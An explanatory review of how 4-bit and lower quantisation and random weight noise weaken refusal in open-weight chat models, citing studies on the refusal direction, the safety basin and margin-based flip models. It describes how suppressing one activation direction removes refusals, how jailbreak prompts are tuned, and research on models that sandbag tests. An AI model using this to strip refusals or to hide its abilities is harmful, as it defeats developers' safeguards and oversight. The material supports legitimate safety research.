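# How Quantisation and Weight Noise Change Refusal in Open-Weight Language Models

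## How refusal is trained and how quantisation rounds weights

Quantisation shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers at lower precision. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chat assistant, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. Developers usually release these weights at 16 bits each, which counts as full precision. Quantising to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values and reduces the model to a little more than a quarter of its original size.

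Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on breaking into a house. They usually train and test refusal at full precision. A quantised copy that someone later runs on a laptop has slightly different weights, and rounding does not guarantee that it will refuse the same requests. The copy often stays fluent and keeps most of its benchmark performance, so a user has little reason to suspect a change. Researchers who have audited such copies disagree about how much refusal changes and whether it rises or falls.

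The issue arises mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party often makes the quantised copy, or build, with a single command. People quantise models mainly to save memory. The 16-bit file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta, takes up about 15 GiB, and the smallest 3-bit build that Kurt (2026) made for *Which Quantization Should I Use?* was 77% smaller. Smaller builds also run faster, because a computer generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

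Use of these builds has grown quickly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that quantised models' share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, up to August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), wrote that by May 2026 the site held 176,000 public models in GGUF, a common file format for running models locally, and that users had been adding more than 9,000 a month that spring. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, lists Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site.

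Download counts are only a proxy for use, and likes show a different pattern. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that quantised models made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth of its sample and 31.1% of the least-liked four fifths. The paper suggests that people treat a quantised build as the deployment version of a model they already know. If so, users may well extend the original's reputation for safety to the build.

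### How post-training teaches refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a huge body of text. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then turn it into a chat model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates replies, a separate model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a scoring model. All three methods change the model's weights rather than adding a separate rule or filter. Refusal depends on the same weights that let the model write French or do arithmetic, so rounding them can affect refusal.

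Two earlier results on open models help explain how it might. The first comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that post-training mostly changes how a reply begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat model from Google's Gemma family opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base versions, which have had no refusal training. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it started its own replies, but to only 2.1% when the reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot".

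Qi and colleagues also compared each chat model's token predictions with its base model's over the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model that has begun to comply is likely to continue. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half when the reply already contained the first tokens of a harmful answer.

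They attribute this to ordinary training, which gives a model almost no practice at refusing once it has started to help. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. The shallowness results from current training methods, and developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

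The second result concerns activations, the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes text. At each layer and each token the activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful requests, averaged those for harmless ones, and subtracted:

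r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The difference r is the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, suppressing this one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the direction changed the behaviour.

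The single refusal direction is still useful to measure, but it isn't the whole mechanism. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech or declining a question with missing information. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Pushing the activations along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews further work in which researchers found families of directions that control refusal and a separate direction that represents whether a request is harmful. A model may therefore represent a request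 as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

Kaya links this to quantisation, suggesting that if refusal depends on a few tokens and one direction, it may be sensitive to any weight change about as large as those caused by rounding. Whether it is depends on what rounding does to the weights.

### Rounding a group of weights

Quantisation tools work on small groups of weights, commonly 32, 64 or 128 at a time. Take a group whose smallest weight is −0.12 and whose largest is 0.18. Four bits can encode 16 different values, so the tool divides the range of 0.30 into 15 equal steps of 0.02. It then replaces each weight w with a whole number q between 0 and 15, and the program that runs the model turns q back into an approximate weight ŵ:

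q = round((w − m) / s)

ŵ = s × q + m

Here s is the scale, or step size (0.02), and m is the offset, the smallest value in the group (−0.12). For a weight of 0.037 the division gives 7.85, which rounds to 8, and 8 × 0.02 − 0.12 is 0.04. The rounding error, the quantised weight minus the original, is 0.003. With 8 bits there are 255 steps of about 0.0012, and the errors shrink accordingly. Five weights from such a group come out like this:

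| Original weight | 4-bit code | 4-bit value | 4-bit error | 8-bit value | 8-bit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.120 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.1200 | 0 |
| −0.051 | 3 | −0.06 | −0.009 | −0.0506 | +0.0004 |
| 0.003 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.003 | 0.0035 | +0.0005 |
| 0.037 | 8 | 0.04 | +0.003 | 0.0365 | −0.0005 |
| 0.180 | 15 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.1800 | 0 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.01 at 4 bits. Kurt gives the usual approximation, which treats errors as spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step. The errors then average zero and have a variance of s²/12, so each extra bit cuts the variance to about a quarter. This approximation describes the size of the errors well enough, but it leaves out that rounding is deterministic, so the same weights and settings give the same errors every time.

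Small groups matter because one unusual weight can reduce the precision of the other weights in its group. If the group above also contained a weight of 0.90, the range would grow to 1.02 and the step to 0.068. The weight of 0.037 would then be rounded to 0.016, an error seven times as large as before.

Smaller groups take more storage because each group needs its own scale and offset. Two 16-bit numbers for every 64 weights add 32 / 64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 5.0. Kaya reports the same totals for builds made with mlx-lm, a tool for running models on Apple computers.

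### Methods of quantisation

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight to the closest value on the grid, as in the worked example. This keeps each weight's own error as small as the grid allows, and it needs no data.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is designed instead to preserve each layer's output. It runs calibration data, a small sample of text, through the model and looks for quantised weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X is the layer's input on that text. After rounding each column of weights, it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel some of the error.

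AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), also uses calibration data, but only to find which weights are multiplied by large activations, because rounding errors in those weights change the output more. It multiplies those weights by a factor greater than one before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged before rounding and reduces the effect of the rounding error. In a 3-bit test on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts reference text) from 23.5 to 11.9, compared with 10.9 at full precision.

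Both methods preserve the model's behaviour on text that resembles the calibration sample. Lin and colleagues drew their sample from pre-training data, and such a sample may contain few or no harmful requests.

K-quants are a family of formats in llama.cpp, a popular program that runs models on ordinary computers and stores them in GGUF files. They group weights into super-blocks of 256, split each super-block into smaller blocks with their own scales, and compress the scales too. In a name like Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits and the M marks a medium-sized variant. Kurt puts this format at roughly 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya measured 5.0 on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, probably because llama.cpp keeps some parts of a model at higher precision and those parts make up a larger share of a small model. It is hard to say exactly what k-quants minimise because, as *Llamas on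 the Web* (2026) points out, their designers never fully explained their reasoning.

MXFP4 is a 4-bit format that recent Nvidia and AMD chips can calculate with directly. *CertiSum* (2026) defines it as a format in which 32 weights share one scale, which must be a power of two, and each weight is rounded to that scale times 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. These values are closer together near zero than at the ends. For the group in the worked example, a scale of 1/32 would fit, and 0.037 would become 0.031, an error about twice as large as with the evenly spaced grid. The shared 8-bit scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25. Nvidia's related NVFP4 format has a more precise scale for every 16 weights and needs 4.5 bits per weight, as calculated in *MXCode* (2026).

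All of these methods can be applied to the weights without rounding the activations. Engineers write W4A16 for a build with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A4 for one that rounds both to 4 bits. W4A4 allows faster arithmetic, but activations change with every prompt, so their rounding error changes too. MXFP4 loses a good deal of accuracy in W4A4 builds. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), developers have therefore used it only for weights, as OpenAI did in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Most builds for laptops and phones also round only the weights.

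### Measuring refusal

Three rates come up in nearly every study of refusal. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, use that name only when someone is trying to get round the refusal, and otherwise call the same share the harmfulness rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. It needs its own test prompts, such as the 250 safe ones in XSTest, because a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful requests.

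The refusal rate and the attack success rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful, for instance by writing nonsense. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) gave human labellers a separate category for gibberish and repetition. It covered 0.7% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full precision and 6.3% from a 2-bit build. A study that counts every non-refusal as harmful would score those replies as a loss of safety.

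A person or a program has to label each reply. The easiest way is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but this misses refusals in unusual words and miscounts replies that apologise and then help. For that reason, Arditi and colleagues reported both a keyword score and a safety score from a second model. Researchers now commonly use a second language model as a judge, and judges often agree well with each other. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a second judge relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them.

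Judges' agreement with people varies more. Kharinaev and colleagues found that their judge matched human labels 92% of the time. Agreement among the five linguists was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In Kaya's tests, which supplied the start of a compliant reply, the judge agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the judge labelled 21% of replies harmful, while human labellers put the figure at 38%. Much of that gap came from replies cut off at 128 tokens just as they were starting to comply, which the human labellers counted as harmful and the judge often did not. This 17-point gap from labelling alone is larger than many of the effects attributed to quantisation, so rates from studies with different judges or length limits are hard to compare. Comparing two builds on the same prompts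 with the same judge is more reliable.

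## What random noise in weights and activations does to refusal

Random noise is the simplest stand-in for rounding error. An experimenter can choose its size and add it without singling out particular weights, so it gives a baseline for how much a weight perturbation of a given size harms refusal, regardless of its pattern.

### The safety basin

Most work on this question starts from an experiment by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took a chat model with weights θ, picked a random direction d, moved the weights along it by varying amounts and measured safety at each stop:

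f(α) = S(θ + α d̂)

S is the attack success rate and α sets how far the weights move. Some layers have much larger weights than others, so the researchers scaled the random direction separately for each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which measures their overall size. With this scaling, α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its own norm, so results from different models can be compared.

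The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2. The researchers tested each model at about 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, each time using the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. A reply counted as a successful attack if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

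All four models kept refusing within a region around their original weights. Outside that region, the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues called the region the safety basin and found it again with a second set of prompts and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, in place of the keyword list. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

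By contrast, Llama 2's capability scores changed gradually, with no sudden drop, on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Scores on two subjects peaked slightly away from the original weights, at α = 0.2 for abstract algebra and α = 0.15 for US foreign policy, though these peaks may be due to chance.

The sample replies from Llama 2 show that either refusal or arithmetic can fail while the other still works. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple sum about a start-up's spending but began to answer a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but got the sum wrong. At ±0.5, it answered both with nonsense.

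The keyword list counts the nonsense as a successful attack, which affects how to interpret the step. Peng and colleagues checked the model's fluency and found that perplexity stayed low except beyond |α| = 0.4, even where the attack success rate was high. So the model fluently complies with harmful requests in one band, while in a region outside that band "attack success" mostly means that the model is broken. The keyword list can also overcount refusals. Llama 2's base model sometimes repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the list counted this as refusing.

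To compare models, Peng and colleagues summarised each basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α)) for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(α) < 100

If the attack success rates at five stops were 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100%, the score would leave out the last and average 100 minus each of the others, giving the mean of 100, 100, 90 and 40, or 82.5. The researchers averaged over three random directions, which was enough for a stable result. Llama 3 scored highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Without perturbation the four models were nearly the same, with attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on all 520 AdvBench requests, so the score measures a difference in robustness that an ordinary safety test does not show.

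VISAGE has limits as a guide to quantisation. Because it leaves out the sampled points where every attack succeeds, it measures the basin's depth but not its width, and Peng and colleagues leave a measure of width to future work. The score also depends on the system prompt. An earlier version of Mistral scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 with none, although the weights were the same.

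### Directions in which the basin is narrow

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's weights could move in two chosen directions, rather than random ones, before the model became unsafe. The alignment direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model, so it represents what post-training changed. The harmful direction is the change in weights produced by further training on harmful examples.

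| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The ratios are more informative than the absolute values. Yang and colleagues define their directions as having length one, whereas Peng and colleagues scale theirs to each layer, so the tolerances can't be placed on the α scale above. The basin is still far from round, since it is 13 to 67 times narrower in one direction than in another.

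Movement at right angles to the alignment direction, which Yang and colleagues describe as the dangerous kind, can't always be dangerous. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate movement in random directions fairly well. The danger seems to come from particular directions, such as the harmful one.

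Random noise in the weights hardly moves a model along any one direction. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine similarity between two random directions as √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights that is about 0.00001, so noise equal to 10% of the norm shifts the model along a given direction by about a millionth of the norm. Rounding error isn't random, though. If its pattern lined up even slightly with a direction that refusal is sensitive to, it could do far more harm than random noise of the same size.

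### Gradual losses

Newer measurements show refusal weakening well before any sudden drop. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, perturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They added Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to all the weights, or to the activations, scaled to the activations' usual spread. They also quantised the model to 4-bit weights, with activations at 16 bits (W4A16) or 4 bits (W4A4).

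They scored the replies in three ways. HarmBench's classifier judges whether a reply fulfils the harmful request, Llama Guard 3 judges whether the reply is unsafe, and a keyword test checks for a refusal phrase at the start. The last three columns give the attack success rate by each measure. Benchmark accuracy is an average over 11 tasks.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
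|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| W4A16 | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| W4A4 | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 5% | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
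| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the weight noise level σ absolute but give no units. It can't be in raw weight units, because the weights of a model like this are mostly 0.01 to 0.02 in size, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be far larger than that. σ is much more likely to be in thousandths. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used standard deviations of up to 0.01 in raw units, beyond which models became incoherent, and settled on 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B. If σ is in thousandths, σ = 1 adds noise of about 5% to 10% of the weight norm, and σ = 2 about 10% to 20%.

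Liu and colleagues probably don't use σ to mean the same thing throughout their paper. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct after extra safety training, they list a perplexity at σ = 2 of 22.5 in one table and 12.4 in another, even though the versions in the two tables differ only by a few light training steps and have the same perplexity without noise.

W4A16 quantisation nearly doubled the attack success rate on the HarmBench classifier, from 10.7% to 21.0%, while perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 9.0. The strongest weight noise raised perplexity much more, to 20.8, but raised the attack success rate only to 16.7%, so the version with lower perplexity gave more harmful answers.

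The gap between W4A16 (21.0%) and the strongest noise (16.7%) could be chance, since it is only about 13 replies if the test used 300 prompts, as the percentages suggest. On the other two measures, the strongest noise had a higher attack success rate than W4A16. The comparison with the mildest weight noise (σ = 1) is firmer. Perplexity was higher with that noise than under W4A16, yet W4A16 had the higher attack success rate on all three measures, by 6 to 7 points.

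W4A4 and weight noise at σ = 1.5 match even more closely in perplexity, at 13.9 each. W4A4 had roughly twice the attack success rate or more on two measures and was 10 points higher on the third. But it also lost more benchmark accuracy, and in most columns its results resemble those for 10% activation noise. That makes sense, because W4A4 rounds activations as well as weights.

These results don't yet show that rounding harms refusal more than noise of the same size. Liu and colleagues added noise to all the parameters, whereas quantisation tools often leave some, such as the token embeddings, at full precision. Noise in those parameters might raise perplexity without affecting refusal much. A fair test would match the noise to the rounding error from real quantisation.

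The results for the original Qwen2-7B-Instruct are another reason not to generalise from Llama 3. W4A16 slightly lowered its attack success rate on the HarmBench classifier, from 29.7% to 27.7%, and left the keyword score unchanged at 33.3%. W4A4 raised its perplexity above 3,000 and left it unable to write a sentence. Its attack success rate was then 100% on the keyword test, 72% on Llama Guard 3 and 0% on the HarmBench classifier. Only the 0% is sensible for a model in that state. Llama Guard 3's 72% also weakens the reassurance that Peng and colleagues drew from Llama Guard 2, since it shows that a classifier of this family can label broken text as unsafe.

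Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models and found that harmful outputs rose by as much as 27%. Deeper safety fine-tuning gave no added protection, although Liu and colleagues reduced the damage with extra training. The noise left step-by-step reasoning largely intact, which again suggests that refusal can weaken while other abilities hold.

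*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to activations could also produce unsafe replies. The location of the most vulnerable layer was unstable and shifted after training meant to make the model more robust, but some requests were vulnerable at every layer.

### Whether gradual losses contradict the basin

Two studies of weight noise appear at first to conflict. Peng and colleagues, who included Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their tests, found that the attack success rate stayed flat under small perturbations and then rose sharply past a threshold. Liu and colleagues perturbed the same model and saw the rate rise at each level of noise, probably at distances of 5% to 20% of the weight norm.

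Much of the difference probably comes from the requests. Without noise, Llama 3 failed to refuse 0.4% of AdvBench requests and 10.7% of HarmBench ones, so HarmBench contains many more requests that the model only just refuses or doesn't refuse. If each request stops being refused at its own noise level, failures will rise abruptly on a set of blatant requests with similar thresholds and gradually on a mixed set. Gu and colleagues' observation that some requests are vulnerable at every layer is consistent with this.

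The basin experiment was also too coarse to detect small losses. With 80 prompts, a model could have a true failure rate of almost 4% and still show no failures. The perturbation sizes tested were about 0.05 apart, far enough to make a fairly steep slope look like a step. Llama 3 has no default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama 2's, which tells the model at some length to be safe. This raised its VISAGE score from 81.1 to 90.4.

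The basin therefore mainly shows that a model keeps refusing blatant requests under a fair amount of random weight noise. It is much weaker evidence about borderline requests, and it provides no direct evidence about activation noise, which doesn't change the weights.

### Where rounding falls on the basin's scale

The α scale can be used to estimate how far rounding moves a model. The estimate below is my own rough calculation, not a published measurement. It assumes round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, and normally distributed weights with standard deviation w.

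1. The gap between the smallest and largest of 64 values drawn from a bell curve is about 4.7w on average.
2. With b bits there are 2ᵇ − 1 steps across that gap, so the step size is s = 4.7w / (2ᵇ − 1).
3. By the usual approximation, the rounding errors have a variance of s²/12, so a typical error is s/√12, or about 0.29s.
4. The norm of N weights is about w√N and the norm of their errors is about 0.29s√N. The number of weights cancels out, which leaves an error of 0.29s/w, or about 1.36 / (2ᵇ − 1), as a share of the norm.

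| Bits | Step size | Rounding error as a share of the weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02w | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.31w | 9% |
| 3 | 0.67w | 19% |
| 2 | 1.57w | 45% |

Group size makes a modest difference. At 4 bits, the share is about 8% with groups of 32 and 10% with groups of 128.

Rounding to 8 bits produces an error only a tenth of the distance between two of Peng and colleagues' test points. At 4 bits the error is well below 0.25, the distance at which Llama 2 complied in one direction and refused in the other. At 3 bits it is close to 0.25, and at 2 bits it exceeds 0.4, where random noise made the model lose its fluency. If rounding error behaved like random noise, we would expect the model to keep refusing blatantly harmful requests at 8 and 4 bits, but this would be doubtful at 3 bits and meaningless to test at 2.

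In real groups, unusually large weights make the error bigger than calculated, while good tools reduce it by using better-chosen scales or keeping some parts of the model at higher precision. With GPTQ, which is designed to preserve each layer's output, the size of the weight error can overstate the harm. The 2-bit build that Kharinaev and colleagues tested also produced far less gibberish than expected from random noise equal to 45% of the norm.

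The larger problem is that the basin was mapped with random directions. A 9% rounding error and 9% random noise move the weights equally far, but in different directions. If Llama 3's weights are around 0.01 to 0.02 in size, a typical 9% error is about 0.0009 to 0.0018, which is within the range of weight noise that Liu and colleagues tried. W4A16 damaged perplexity less than any of that noise did, but it damaged refusal more, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and the size of the error alone doesn't explain both effects.

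### When noise makes a model safer or more capable

Noise doesn't always weaken refusal. Some jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get round a model's refusals) are written by an automated search that tunes the wording against one model, and these can stop working when the weights change slightly. Peng and colleagues tried such prompts on perturbed copies of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that some copies resisted them much better than the originals. The evidence for Llama 2 is thin because it rests on six prompts, four of which worked on the unperturbed model.

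*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that adds random noise to the numbers representing the input and combines the results as the model generates each token. Peng and colleagues caution that an attacker could respond by searching for prompts that work on many perturbed copies at once.

This could be one reason audits of quantised models disagree about whether quantisation strengthens or weakens refusal. An audit that reuses jailbreak prompts tuned to the full-precision model may find that a quantised build resists them better, while an audit with plain harmful requests finds that the same build refuses less. The first result would be weak evidence of how well the build resists prompts tuned to it.

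Noise can also bring back abilities that a model has been hiding. Tice and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. When they added noise to the weights of models instructed or trained to underperform, the models' scores often rose, whereas ordinary models got steadily worse. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report recovering the full performance of Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

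They suggest that noise disrupts whatever makes the model underperform while leaving much of its ability in place. Noise may disrupt refusal in a similar way, because post-training adds refusal on top of abilities the model already has. However, adding noise is not a dependable test for sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried it on models trained to hide their abilities, and it raised performance only some of the time.

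## Why small changes flip borderline replies

The same noise overturns some refusals and leaves others intact, probably because the model favours refusing over complying by a wide margin on some prompts and a narrow one on others. At each step of a reply, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If "I" (as in "I cannot") has a logit of 14 and "Sure" has 11, the margin is 3. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, the model refuses as long as the margin is positive. Noise that lowers the margin by 2 would leave this refusal in place, but it would turn a margin of 1 into −1 and could change the whole reply, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

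Using a single pair of tokens is a simplification, because a refusal can open in many ways and a reply can change course later. But Qi and colleagues found that post-training mostly affects a reply's opening tokens, so they are a sensible place to measure the margin.

### From rounding error to a flip

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a benchmark for stereotyping in quantised models, sets out how rounding leads to a changed reply:

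1. Rounding changes the weights by a small amount Δ.
2. The margin m moves by roughly ε = ∇m · Δ. This multiplies each weight's rounding error by the margin's sensitivity to that weight, then adds up the products.
3. If the errors are unrelated to the sensitivities, most of the products cancel. What remains behaves like a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ.
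4. The new margin is m + ε. The reply flips if ε carries the margin across zero.

The chance of a flip is therefore

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here σ measures movement in the margin, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same letter for noise in the weights.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% |
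| 1σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2% |
| 3σ | 0.1% |
| 4σ | 0.003% |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, and therefore σ. A refusal 4σ from the boundary at 4 bits would be about 2σ away at 3 bits and 1σ away at 2 bits, so its chance of flipping would rise from 0.003% to 2% to 16%. This is one possible explanation for the sharp edge of the safety basin, since a refusal can look completely stable until the noise becomes comparable to its margin.

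Ferrara's measurements fit this account for blatant requests. Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests in every quantised build, including one at 2.8 bits per weight. Ferrara argues that post-training gives such refusals wide margins but doesn't directly train a model to avoid volunteering stereotypes, so avoidance of stereotypes should weaken first. The evidence for this second part is unsettled. Stereotyping rose from 4.2% to 7.8% as precision fell when one judge model scored the replies, but stayed roughly flat at 24% to 27% when an independent judge scored them. Ferrara didn't measure the margins, so the steady refusal rate doesn't confirm the account.

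### How symmetric noise can lower refusal

Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts and answers 20, and every prompt lies exactly one σ from the boundary. Noise flips 16% of each group, so the model loses about 16 refusals and gains about 3. Its refusal rate falls from 83% to 73% because more prompts started on the refusing side, even though the noise is equally likely to flip a prompt in either direction.

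The size of this drop depends on the assumption that every prompt is equally far from the boundary. In practice margins vary, and if a model refuses most of a test set, the few prompts it answers may well lie close to the boundary, where they flip easily. Suppose instead that the margins of 1,200 prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the model refuses 1,000 of them. The refusal rate is Φ(μ/τ) before the noise and Φ(μ/√(τ² + σ²)) after it. If σ is 0.3 times τ, the model loses about 42 refusals and gains about 30. About 6% of replies flip, but the refusal rate falls only from 83.3% to 82.3%.

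In this version, symmetric noise always moves the refusal rate towards 50%. It slightly lowers refusal on test sets the model mostly refuses, such as plain harmful requests, and slightly raises it on those the model mostly answers, such as harmless requests or effective jailbreaks. Two audits of the same build could therefore find opposite changes if they used different test sets, although symmetric noise alone would seldom make those changes large.

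### Testing the margin account

The most detailed test uses reward models, which score replies in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, gave eight of these models 2,985 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt, and recorded which reply scored higher. The margin here is the difference between the two scores. They quantised each model to 4 bits by up to four methods and measured σ directly, as the standard deviation of the changes in margin.

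Across 30 combinations of model and method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred within two σ of the boundary. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30, typically by 20% to 45%. The formula also helps explain why small models are more fragile. With NF4, a common 4-bit format, 24.9% of a 0.6-billion-parameter model's comparisons lay within two σ of the boundary, against 7.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

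The formula did worse on chat models acting as judges, which choose between two replies by answering "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six settings. For Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Some of the decisions that flipped were three to five σ from the boundary, where, under a bell curve, almost none would flip. This failure matters more for refusal than the success with reward models, because a judge produces its answer by comparing token logits, as a chat model does when it starts a refusal.

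Research on refusal supports the same conclusion. In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, as summarised by Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding error, using the margin at the first token. The noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model. The margin therefore seems to be a good guide to which refusals will flip, but not to how many.

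One possible reason is that σ differs between prompts. Suppose the overall σ is 1, but a tenth of prompts have a σ of 3 and the rest have a σ of 0.33. With a margin of 3, the formula predicts a 0.1% chance of a flip, but the true average is 1.6%. With a margin of 0.5, it predicts 31%, but the true average is about 10%. Uneven noise could therefore make the formula predict too many flips near the boundary and too few far from it. This might explain the results for both the reward models and the judges.

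Some evidence suggests that quantisation noise affects some inputs more than others. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors on individual texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so a text with large errors under one method usually has large errors under the others too. But they used ordinary web text, and the pattern may differ for harmful requests.

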